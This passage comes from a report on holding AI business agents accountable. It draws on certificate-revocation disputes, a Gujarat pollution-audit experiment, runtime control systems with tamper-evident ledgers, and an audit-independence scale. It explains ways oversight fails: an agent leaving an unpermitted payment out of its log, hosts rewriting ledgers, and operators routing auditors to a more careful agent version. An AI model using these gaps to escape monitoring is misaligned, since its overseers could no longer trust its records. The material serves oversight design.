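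In this case DigiCert controlled revocation, though the court could forbid it to revoke one certificate. Google declined to make the decision, saying that it had no authority to grant exceptions to the common rules, that it wasn't demanding a particular course of action, and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The browser makers could have punished DigiCert afterwards, as they had just punished Entrust, but they kept trusting it. Chrome's representative wrote that this delay alone didn't justify enforcement and accepted that customers had faced real difficulties.

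The court order also shows a risk of giving an outside body the power to shut down AI agents. A customer can sue that body as easily as it can sue the operator, and the judge may see only the contract the customer chooses to file. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a CA/Browser Forum presentation for certificate authorities and browser makers, noted that the Utah court had not received all of the contract documents. It proposed clearer contracts, a prepared industry response, and a requirement that authorities contest such orders. Another participant in Ladd's discussion worried that a court order might turn out to be cheaper than replacing certificates, which would give companies a reason to sue every time.

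### Who judges the browser makers

The browser makers have interests of their own, and Google has the most. It makes the most widely used browser, runs several of the logs, and issues certificates through its subsidiary, Google Trust Services. When Chrome stopped trusting Entrust, Google removed a competitor of that subsidiary. If Google Trust Services broke the rules, Google would have to judge itself. The accountants' code classes such conflicts as self-interest and self-review threats. An authority that loses Chrome's trust also has no independent tribunal to appeal to.

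The browser makers' best defence is that they work largely in public. The authorities vote on the common rules, and each browser maker also publishes its own policy. An authority that breaks a rule must post a report with a timeline and causes on a public site that Mozilla runs, and answer questions from anyone. People outside Google could therefore read Entrust's refusal and check the certificates in the logs. Apple and Mozilla also reached their own decisions. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 incidents open at some point between January and 20 May 2024, 25 of them delays in revocation. So Entrust did not lose its place for a single late revocation. The count also suggests that browser makers had tolerated lateness for a long time.

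But the system is not fully open. DigiCert's talks with the browser makers on 30 July were private, and Google posted a summary only after participants asked. An issuer's size may also affect how browser makers treat it. DigiCert had about 20 million valid certificates, according to heise online's *DigiCert*, and a participant in a later discussion asked whether it was too big to fail. The browser makers can fairly answer that Entrust had broken promises for years, but a threat to stop trusting DigiCert would be hard to carry out.

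Public questioning also depends on people who aren't afraid to ask. In November 2024 DigiCert's lawyers wrote to Sectigo demanding that its compliance chief, Tim Callan, stop asking questions about the court order on the incident site. They also mentioned legal action. Sectigo's general counsel published the letter the following February (Holland, in *DigiCert*). DigiCert first defended the letter as protection against a competitor's misleading statements, then said it regretted sending it. Sectigo had a commercial interest in embarrassing DigiCert, but a competitor is often the only outsider with the knowledge and money to keep asking. Another participant, who had received baseless legal threats before, wrote that he could not take the same risk.

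Public evidence therefore limits what a browser maker can plausibly claim about a certificate authority, but it doesn't give the authority a neutral judge. AI regulation could provide one by letting a court or tribunal review a shutdown soon after it happens, as long as the system stays off until the court or tribunal rules.

### Shorter lifetimes

Since 2024 the industry has worked to make revocation matter less. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted, with no votes against, to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days in stages. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. In *Root Causes 456*, a Sectigo podcast, Soroko and Callan (2025) had already linked the proposed 47-day limit to the previous year's run of incidents.

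Without revocation, a key stolen at a random moment would stay usable for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That average was 199 days under the old limit on lifetimes, is 100 days now and will be about 24 days in 2029. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has offered everyone certificates that last about six days. The common rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes. DigiCert needed five days to revoke its 83,267 certificates, and nearly all of them would have expired by then without anyone deciding to revoke them if they had been six-day certificates.

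Expiry also changes what a customer resisting revocation must ask a court to do. Alegeus asked for an order stopping DigiCert from revoking an existing certificate. With a six-day certificate, it would soon have needed an order forcing DigiCert to issue a new one, and judges are usually more reluctant to order a company to act than to order it to wait.

Short lifetimes only work if software replaces the certificates automatically. DigiCert reported that even some customers with automation couldn't replace theirs within 24 hours, and it promised to support a protocol that lets an authority tell a customer's software to renew early. Frequent renewal is also risky, because if an authority's systems fail for a week, every site with a six-day certificate from it goes down. An authority can also cut off a customer by refusing the next renewal, just as a model supplier can by refusing to renew an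 expiring key.

Browser makers have also tightened the rules on ordinary revocation. In February 2025, Wilson's *Proposal to Close Delayed Revocation Incidents* recommended closing 21 cases of late revocation, including DigiCert's, once the certificate authorities had finished their promised repairs. He thought new language in Mozilla's policy would deal with future delays. In October 2025, DigiCert stopped supporting the type of domain check that had caused its trouble, according to its guide *Use the DNS CNAME DCV method*.

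The furniture maker's bank could also use short-lived credentials. It could give the purchasing agent payment permission that lasted one hour, and renew it only if the operator's monitoring software showed no open alerts. The first false payment would still have gone through. But the employee who spent the day investigating would not have had to decide whether to suspend the agent, because its permission would have run out within the hour. This arrangement would tempt the operator to close alerts too quickly, so the bank would need a record of who closed each one and why.

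## Factory audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Site owners pay the certificate authorities that check their claims, and auditors in most industries are in a similar position. It is usually hard to tell how much this affects auditors' reports, because nobody else measures the same thing at the same time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories kept choosing and paying their pollution auditors and others lost that power. The economists also arranged for someone else to take the same measurements as the auditors.

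### How the audits normally worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required yearly environmental audits from factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The firm sent its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court tried to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

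Even so, the factories, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. An auditor who agreed on the result with the factory beforehand could skip the laboratory tests and charge less than an honest competitor. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

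### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers, working with the board, randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit and a modest profit, from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not which plants the colleges would revisit.

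In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings of that pollutant vary. They averaged the results for six water pollutants and for three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An exact match with the colleges would score zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so the formula detected steady bias better than carelessness.

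Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges found.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

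If the cluster just under the limit had an innocent explanation, the colleges would have found the same cluster. Plants might, for example, clean up only as much as the law demands, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could just meet.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
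| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passing readings over the colleges', all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between auditors' and colleges' readings, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

These gaps are large. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so an understatement of 0.30 standard deviations would amount to about twice the limit. The new system removed most but not all of the false reporting, since auditors still put far more plants just under the limit than the colleges did.

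Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. The improvement therefore didn't come from the lottery attracting more honest firms, or from firms becoming more careful at every plant because they had more money.

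### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction was mainly in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the limit.

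The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the board applied its penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system also affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

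So accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was willing to shut a plant down. An honest audit of an AI system will probably do little unless someone who reads it can restrict the system.

The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and they count only equipment in the cost of cleaning up.

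### Four changes, one result

Every plant in the new system received all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. And an auditor who is assigned to a plant but paid too little can't afford to do the tests.

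The evidence is weaker on two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the repeat visits. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. That suggests the bonus worked, but it started for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a repeat visit reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid the auditor, so the fear of a second measurement may have some effect by itself.

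Payment was one of four changes in the trial, so a law that only moved the auditor's fee into a public fund would be untested. Later writers have sometimes credited payment with the whole result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for third-party audits of AI, cites the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool of government money instead of by the firm, although the researchers had raised the money for the study.

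Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors by software and fixing their fees, which the factories still pay. By 2019 it had not introduced on-site repeat measurements, and a former official told 3ie that it had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but made no changes.

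India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment of auditors nationwide. Its Environment Audit Rules also forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a project or to audit their own earlier work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. Random assignment is the cheapest of these measures to administer. Without repeat readings, the government will find it hard to tell whether audits have become more accurate.

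### Italy and South Korea

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the choice of auditor separately from the auditor's pay. Italian mayors used to control who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's three-year term ran out, between late 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one. The draw raised budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax. National rules on auditors' pay stayed the same, so pay can't explain the change.

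But the draw also changed more than who chose the auditors. It brought in thousands of new auditors and almost ended reappointments, whereas 57% of auditors had been reappointed before. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and Italian municipal auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them. The effects were largest where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors, but Vannutelli notes in a later abstract that they also grew with the auditor's expertise. So a regulator that drew independent but inexperienced auditors might lose some of the benefit. In December 2019 large municipalities regained the right to name the heads of their audit boards.

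The results from South Korea are mixed. Its financial regulator has long assigned auditors to some companies. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found fewer signs of inflated profits at companies with assigned auditors. But Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found that a company's audits were no better in years when the regulator chose its auditor. They question whether letting clients hire and fire auditors threatens independence at all.

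South Korea later extended auditor assignment to many more companies, which now choose their own auditor for six years and then use one chosen by the regulator for the next three. Kim and Kim associate this rule with better financial reporting. Two articles in the September 2025 issue of a Korean accounting journal report conflicting findings on audit quality. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average after assignment, but improved at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) found that audit quality rose after assignment, especially where auditors put in more effort, and fell again when the assignment ended.

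One possible reason for the first article's result is that a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch, which is worthwhile only when the old one has grown too close to the client. But the disagreement also arises because true profit is hard to measure. The Gujarat researchers could send someone to measure a chimney's emissions again, whereas accounting researchers have no such check on a company's profit. They rely on indirect signs such as discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that a statistical model attributes to managers' accounting choices. The Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reported that when these accruals fell after the reform, companies objected that assigned auditors might simply be insisting on the most conventional accounting treatment.

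South Korea also changed who chose the auditor, but it didn't set a flat fee. The average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million after the reform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden*. Some of the increase came from new standards for the number of hours an audit should take. But a company that can't refuse its auditor is also in a poor position to bargain over the fee, a problem Gujarat avoided by fixing the fee.

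### Choosing auditors for AI companies

Many proposed safeguards for AI auditors resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. These rules are sensible, but none stops a company from picking a lenient auditor. Large online platforms in the European Union already choose and pay their own auditors.

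*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a new model to auditors whom its developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers letting a public body appoint private auditors. According to the paper, this would probably reduce conflicts of interest, though an auditor could still hope to sell the company other services. It would probably also cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to evidence than a public authority would. Access matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor could put a probe in the chimney. If a randomly assigned AI auditor sees only what the developer provides, the auditor may report honestly but rely on poor evidence.

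Some properties of an AI system can be measured again to check an auditor's report. Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent pays 5% of forged invoices. If an auditor sends it 200 forgeries, it should pay about ten, and the number will usually fall between four and sixteen. If the auditor reports one payment and a second team counts eleven, the auditor needs to explain the difference. The test is easy to repeat, provided the operator keeps the same version of the agent available.

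A smaller lie is harder to catch, because an auditor who changed ten payments to seven would pass most individual checks, and the bias would show only in the average over many clients. The Gujarat researchers could average over hundreds of plants. Businesses use enough payment agents for the same approach to work, but only a handful of companies build the largest models, which is too few to average over.

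The second test also needs to be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days, so even an honest auditor's reading might have been too low. An operator that recognised the auditor's invoices could send them to a more careful version of the agent. The second team should send its forgeries through ordinary customer accounts, with the customers' consent.

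Other risks can't be measured directly, as emissions from a chimney can. Nobody can measure whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, or whether a developer's managers would halt a profitable system in an emergency. A second team can repeat a laboratory test of what the model knows about pathogens, but the test is only an indirect sign of the danger, much like accruals in Korea. A flat fee is safer than accuracy pay for these questions, because auditors who earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team would have a reason to report whatever they expected that team to report.

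Failure attribution is somewhere in between. An accident happens once, but a second investigator can study the same records without seeing the first one's conclusion. If the two investigators agree, the finding probably doesn't depend on who wrote it, although both may have made the same mistake. If they disagree, the customer learns that the cause is less certain than it seemed from the operator's report.

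A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can evaluate the largest AI models. An auditor who expects to draw the same developer again soon has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and this approach would also fit audits of the largest models' developers. A public body could appoint an auditor for several years at a fixed fee, bar it from selling the developer anything else, and have another team repeat a sample of its tests.

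For ordinary business agents, nearly the full set of Gujarat reforms looks practical. Operators could pay a flat fee into a common fund, whose managers would assign auditors at random and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. The fund would have to be independent of the operators, or they would together regain the power over auditors that each had given up.

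## A control system for business agents whose records customers can check

A second audit team can measure how often a payment agent pays forged invoices, but to find out why the agent paid one particular invoice last March, it needs a trustworthy record made at the time. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system that permits or refuses each of an agent's actions in advance and keeps a record that customers can check without the vendor's help. Both authors work at Aurite AI, which sells the system. Aurite runs it only in a small number of private pilots, and the paper reports no measured results.

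### Why an agent's own checks make weak evidence

The most common way to control an agent is to put the checks inside its own program. The same team then writes the agent and the checks, releases them together and faces the same deadlines for both. A bug in the program, or an intruder who takes it over, can disable the checks and falsify the log. Outsiders therefore have good reason to doubt the log in a dispute, even if it is accurate.

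An auditor who has only the agent's log can't detect an action the agent left out, however carefully they read it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows this with an example about emails that works equally well for payments. Suppose an agent has permission to make two payments, but makes a third and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical to the one it would have produced by making only the two permitted payments, so any rule that relies on the log alone must give the same verdict in both cases. A separate gateway that handled every payment would record the third one, and an auditor with a complete, independent list of permissions could then prove the violation.

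Logs kept honestly also leave out a lot. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that programmers write most logs to help fix faults, and each records whatever they find useful. According to Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, current tools often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Some record that an agent queried a database but not the query or the result. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against later changes.

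One missing field can make a log useless for a particular question. Suppose the furniture maker requires a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, rather than compliance or a violation. Leaving out retries can mislead readers of the log. An agent might have a request refused, reword it and get it approved, but a log of only the last attempt would show an ordinary approved payment.

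The evidence that these gaps are widespread is mostly indirect. Nian and colleagues used their own scanning tool on six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws rather than gaps in logs, but a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce records an auditor can trust. The study included no commercial systems, and some companies may keep better records than public code suggests.

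### One payment, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker now runs its own payment agent under Aurite's system, and the fraudster sends the $48,000 invoice again. Before the agent does anything, a helper process running beside it gets a credential from an identity service. The service first checks facts that the agent can't choose, such as where it is running and under which account. The credential expires within minutes. The agent presents it through the connection itself, and the control system ignores any name the agent gives in its request. Otherwise an agent could get another agent's permissions by giving that agent's name.

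The agent then asks for permission to pay. A policy engine, a program that checks requests against the customer's written rules, permits or refuses the payment. It refuses anything that no rule allows. It also records attempts at undefined types of action, so the customer can see what its agents are trying to do and write a rule for it.

The policy engine doesn't need to see the whole invoice. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a companion paper, explains how the agent's software withholds information that the rules don't require. The amount could go to the engine unchanged, because it identifies nobody. The software replaces the payee's details with a yes or no, depending on whether the payee is on the company's list of known payees. The payment memo never leaves the agent's software. If the list identifies payees by bank account, the answer for the fraudster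 is no, and a rule against paying unknown payees stops the payment. But if the list contains only names, the fraudster can use the timber yard's name and get paid.

While handling the same request, the system checks whether anyone has used the stop switch on this agent, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next request even if its credential hasn't expired. In the original fraud, using the switch at the first alert would have prevented the second and third payments, but someone would still have had to decide to use it.

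The system then writes the decision to a hash-linked ledger, like the simplest tamper-evident log for certificates, and signs it with a key reserved for that customer. The entry contains a hash of the full payment details, which the agent's software calculates before it withholds anything. An auditor who later obtains the details can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one in the entry. The hash protects privacy only if the details are hard to guess. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, warns that someone can test likely contents against a hash until one fits. Anyone who had the ledger and knew the furniture maker's suppliers and usual amounts could try this.

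Finally, the furniture maker exports the record and runs a separate verifier on its own computer. The verifier checks the signatures and the links between entries without contacting Aurite. The export must also state which period it covers and whether any entries are missing, because a set of genuine entries can still be incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that their system once got this wrong, and say that an export should count as incomplete whenever the software can't determine whether it is complete.

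The ledger shows whether the system permitted or refused a payment, but not whether the agent made it. The policy engine sends its decision back to the agent, which then pays or doesn't. To find out what the agent did, the furniture maker would have to compare the ledger with its bank statement. A better option would be to have the bank reject any payment that lacks a signed permission.

The record also doesn't show which components the agent was built from. If an attacker had replaced part of its software the day before, every recorded step would look the same. Aurite has a separate tool that examines an agent's components, but has not yet connected it to the control system.

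### Who can rewrite the ledger

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that anyone with access to both the database and the signing keys can change an old entry, recalculate every hash after it and sign the new version. The altered ledger will pass all the verifier's checks. Only someone with an earlier export can see that the two versions differ.

The protection therefore depends on how often someone outside the control system takes a copy. If the furniture maker exports the ledger once a month, the host could rewrite up to a month of entries without being caught, while hourly exports would reduce that to an hour. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar system that lets a customer store just the latest hash in an outside log that nobody can edit. This 32-byte hash is enough to expose a rewrite, but the customer needs a full copy to prove what the original entry contained.

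Full copies also take little storage. In *CATP* (2026), a design for running such controls on a company's own machines, a signed receipt and the log entry it covers take up about two kilobytes. A business that made 500 payments a month would need about one megabyte of storage each month. The bank or an insurer could hold a second set.

Copies don't help if the agent's software supplied a false hash. The control system can't detect this because it never sees the full details. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the risk is limited because a customer that did this would be forging evidence about itself and would be the one harmed. But a company in a dispute with its bank or insurer might gain a great deal from such a forgery. The argument is weaker still when the customer rents the agent, because the operator's software then calculates the hash and the customer bears the loss. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest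 a cryptographic proof that would let the control system check the hash without seeing the details, but Aurite has not built it.

The checking software can fail as well. One of Aurite's verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported this as long as it found no errors, and it found none because it wasn't checking anything. A customer can guard against this by occasionally changing one entry in a copy of the ledger and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

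### What the system costs

Every action has to wait for a network request, a check of the rules and a write to the database. Oswal and Cadeddu give no figures for the delay, but tests of similar systems suggest that it is short. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for their own control system, Aegis, whereas a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in their test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). *CATP* took about 184 milliseconds to issue a signed receipt and 174 to verify one, delays too short for someone paying a timber yard to notice.

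Queues could be a bigger problem. The system has to add entries to a hash-linked ledger one at a time. If each entry took 20 milliseconds and a hundred agents sent requests at once, the last would wait two seconds. The system could reply as soon as it queued the entry and sign it later. But anyone with access to the queue could change the entry before it was signed, and the agent might already have made the payment. A customer that wants strong evidence should therefore accept the wait for large payments.

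The helper process is the largest obstacle to adoption that Oswal and Cadeddu have met, because the customer has to install and register one for every agent. They also report that the first agent under the system needs several times as much code as an uncontrolled one. Later agents can reuse most of that code.

If the control system fails, it refuses every request, so all the agents that depend on it stop. The furniture maker couldn't pay any suppliers until somebody repaired it. Oswal and Cadeddu defend this choice by arguing that a system that permits everything during a failure protects customers only when nothing is wrong. An obvious way to attack such a system would be to disable it first. For supplier payments, a morning's delay is usually acceptable, as long as a person can still pay urgent bills by hand.

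The control system isn't worthwhile for every agent. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simple checks inside the program for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the company and will never need to prove what it did. A payment agent fails at least the last two conditions.

### Four possible hosts

The protection the software offers depends on who runs it, because the host controls the stop switch and usually the database and keys. Aurite's policy engine can run in the customer's cloud account or Aurite's own. An operator that rents out agents, a public body or a group of companies could also host such a system.

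| Host | Who could delay a revocation | Who could alter the log |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company that operates the agent | The operator, which may lose fees while the agent is off | The operator, before anyone outside takes a copy |
| The deployer | The deployer, if stopping the agent would interrupt its business | The deployer, for example to remove an approval it regrets |
| A separate vendor | The vendor, or a customer that has to ask it to act | The vendor, if it holds both the database and the keys |
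| A public or shared registry | The body that reports revocations to the registry, or a registrar that publishes them late | The registrar, though anyone with an earlier signed copy could detect changes |

The AI company can act fastest and see the most, but if it hosted the control system, it would keep the powers it had in the false-invoice case. Moving the system to the underlying model's supplier wouldn't solve this. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that a model supplier sees only the requests to its model and the replies, while the operator controls the agent's tools and the software around them. A supplier such as Anthropic might see the agent's decision to pay an invoice but not whether the bank sent the money.

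If the furniture maker hosts the system, it can stop the agent without calling the operator. But it will also hold the evidence of its own mistakes, including its decision to let the agent pay up to $50,000 without approval, so the operator will have reason to doubt its log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers to build logs and deployers to configure and protect them. This division is practical, but the deployer still has a conflict of interest. Sending each new hash to the other party immediately would let both sides trust the log more. A small business may also have nobody available to stop the agent at night.

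A separate vendor has no direct stake in who caused the false payment, but its income depends on whoever hires it. If operators choose the vendor, one that readily stops agents and hands over embarrassing records may lose business to a more lenient competitor, much as an honest auditor could in Gujarat. The deployer should therefore choose the vendor, or at least have the right to export the ledger directly. The contract should also give control of the signing keys to another company, so that neither can rewrite the ledger alone. It is reassuring that Aurite doesn't exempt its own internal agents from the controls it applies to customers' agents, but as Oswal and Cadeddu concede, this doesn't prove that the controls work.

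A public log can keep evidence entirely outside the host's control. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a design in which every service that an agent contacts signs a receipt for what it saw, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The operator can't forge a receipt because it has none of the signing keys. The furniture maker's bank would issue a receipt for each of the three false payments. The log would miss dealings with services that didn't take part, and it couldn't stop an agent. *AIREP* notes that outside witnesses can also collude with the party they are supposed to check.

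The log will contain personal data no matter who hosts it, and stronger protection against tampering makes that data harder to delete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends limiting the strongest protection to the records that an audit depends on. For the payment agent, these would include approvals, refusals, payments and stops, but not every email the agent read.

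### A public registry with private records

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the host's job. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture has a public registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company and shows whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority, but doesn't publish names or contract terms. A separate "control plane" holds the private records and each agent's current status, and sends out revocations. Each agent also has software, called the "legal interlock", that checks its actions against contracts written partly in code.

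In the paper's example, one bank's agent sends a payment to another bank. Each bank's interlock checks the payment against the contract between them, then signs a statement giving the contract version it applied, its decision and the hash of what the agents exchanged. The system compares the two statements, so neither bank has to rely on the other's record. It normally finds a mismatch only after the payment has gone through, but for risky payments the contract can require both interlocks to approve first. If the furniture maker's bank had taken part, the two could have agreed on this rule for any new account, and the bank would have had a chance to stop the first false payment.

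To revoke an agent's authority, the control plane notifies the agent's interlock, and the system passes the message to the companies the agent deals with. The registry records the change afterwards. A bank that hasn't received the message may keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires, so a one-hour credential limits the delay to an hour. Under common law, a deal the agent makes after being revoked can still bind its company if the other party acted in good faith and hadn't heard of the revocation. The proposed system would record when the company revoked the agent and when each bank's interlock received the message, which would help a court decide who should bear the loss.

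The main risk is that the control plane's operator could delay a revocation or suppress a record. Blycha and colleagues want this operator to owe a court or regulator a duty to keep accurate and confidential records, and the parties could not waive that duty by contract. An operator that serves both sides would also have to be impartial. These duties would give an injured customer a basis for complaint, but the customer would still need evidence of the delay. The registrar could cheat less easily, because anyone with an earlier signed copy of the registry could detect a change. But outside tests can't show whether the registrar publishes every record it holds.

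Blycha and colleagues say the registry should be independent of every company that operates or deploys agents, but leave open whether one organisation could run both the registry and a control plane. No organisation should run both, because it could then delay a revocation and also the public record of it. Blycha and colleagues have not yet analysed what happens when a control plane's operator is malicious or goes offline, and they have published no results from their simulations. The scheme can exclude unregistered agents only where banks and other businesses refuse to deal with them. The company Nooriam developed the proposal's two open protocols, maintains them, and handles testing and certification. Even a government that ran its own registry would therefore depend on Nooriam for the technical rules unless an independent standards body took over, as Blycha and colleagues suggest for later.

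## A scale for grading how independent an audit is

Witnessed ledgers and public registries can preserve honest records, but somebody still has to examine them and sign an opinion. Suppose the furniture maker hires an outside firm to audit its payment agent. The firm has no ties to the agent's operator, so the accountants' rules would count it as independent. But it checks invoices with an AI model from the same family as the agent's, and it works from logs that the operator can edit. It may miss the forged invoice that the agent accepted, and it can't tell whether anyone has changed the logs.

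Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander of Keele University published *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* in September 2026. The paper grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor (P, for principal), how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit (S, for substrate), and who could have altered the evidence (E). The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

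| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What technology they share (S) | What the evidence is (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operator reviews itself | The same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
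| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools; at most the same cloud | Signed records in a log that outside witnesses vouch for |
| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat; the data arrives by a separate route | Signed and witnessed records, with proof of which code produced them |

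On the P scale, the law firm that investigated Cruise and the auditors that Gujarat's factories used to choose would both score 2. The National Transportation Safety Board would score 3.

A higher E grade means the log is protected against a more powerful cheater. At grade 1 the agent can't edit its own log, but the provider hosting it can. At grade 2 a witnessed Merkle log, like the ones for website certificates, exposes any later rewriting, but the provider could still sign an invented record. Grade 3 addresses this with attestation, a signed proof, usually rooted in hardware, of which code produced a record. The agent runs in a protected part of a processor, which calculates a hash of the agent's code and signs it. The auditor compares this hash with that of the approved version and confirms that the key used to sign each record belongs to that code. Attestation doesn't show that the code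 behaved well, and an attacker who breaks the hardware's protection can defeat it.

If the operator or the auditor won't say which model and tools it uses, S can't exceed 1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this limit. It found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. The E grade is the grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on. AI systems may collect evidence and suggest findings, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

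### Three audits of one purchasing agent

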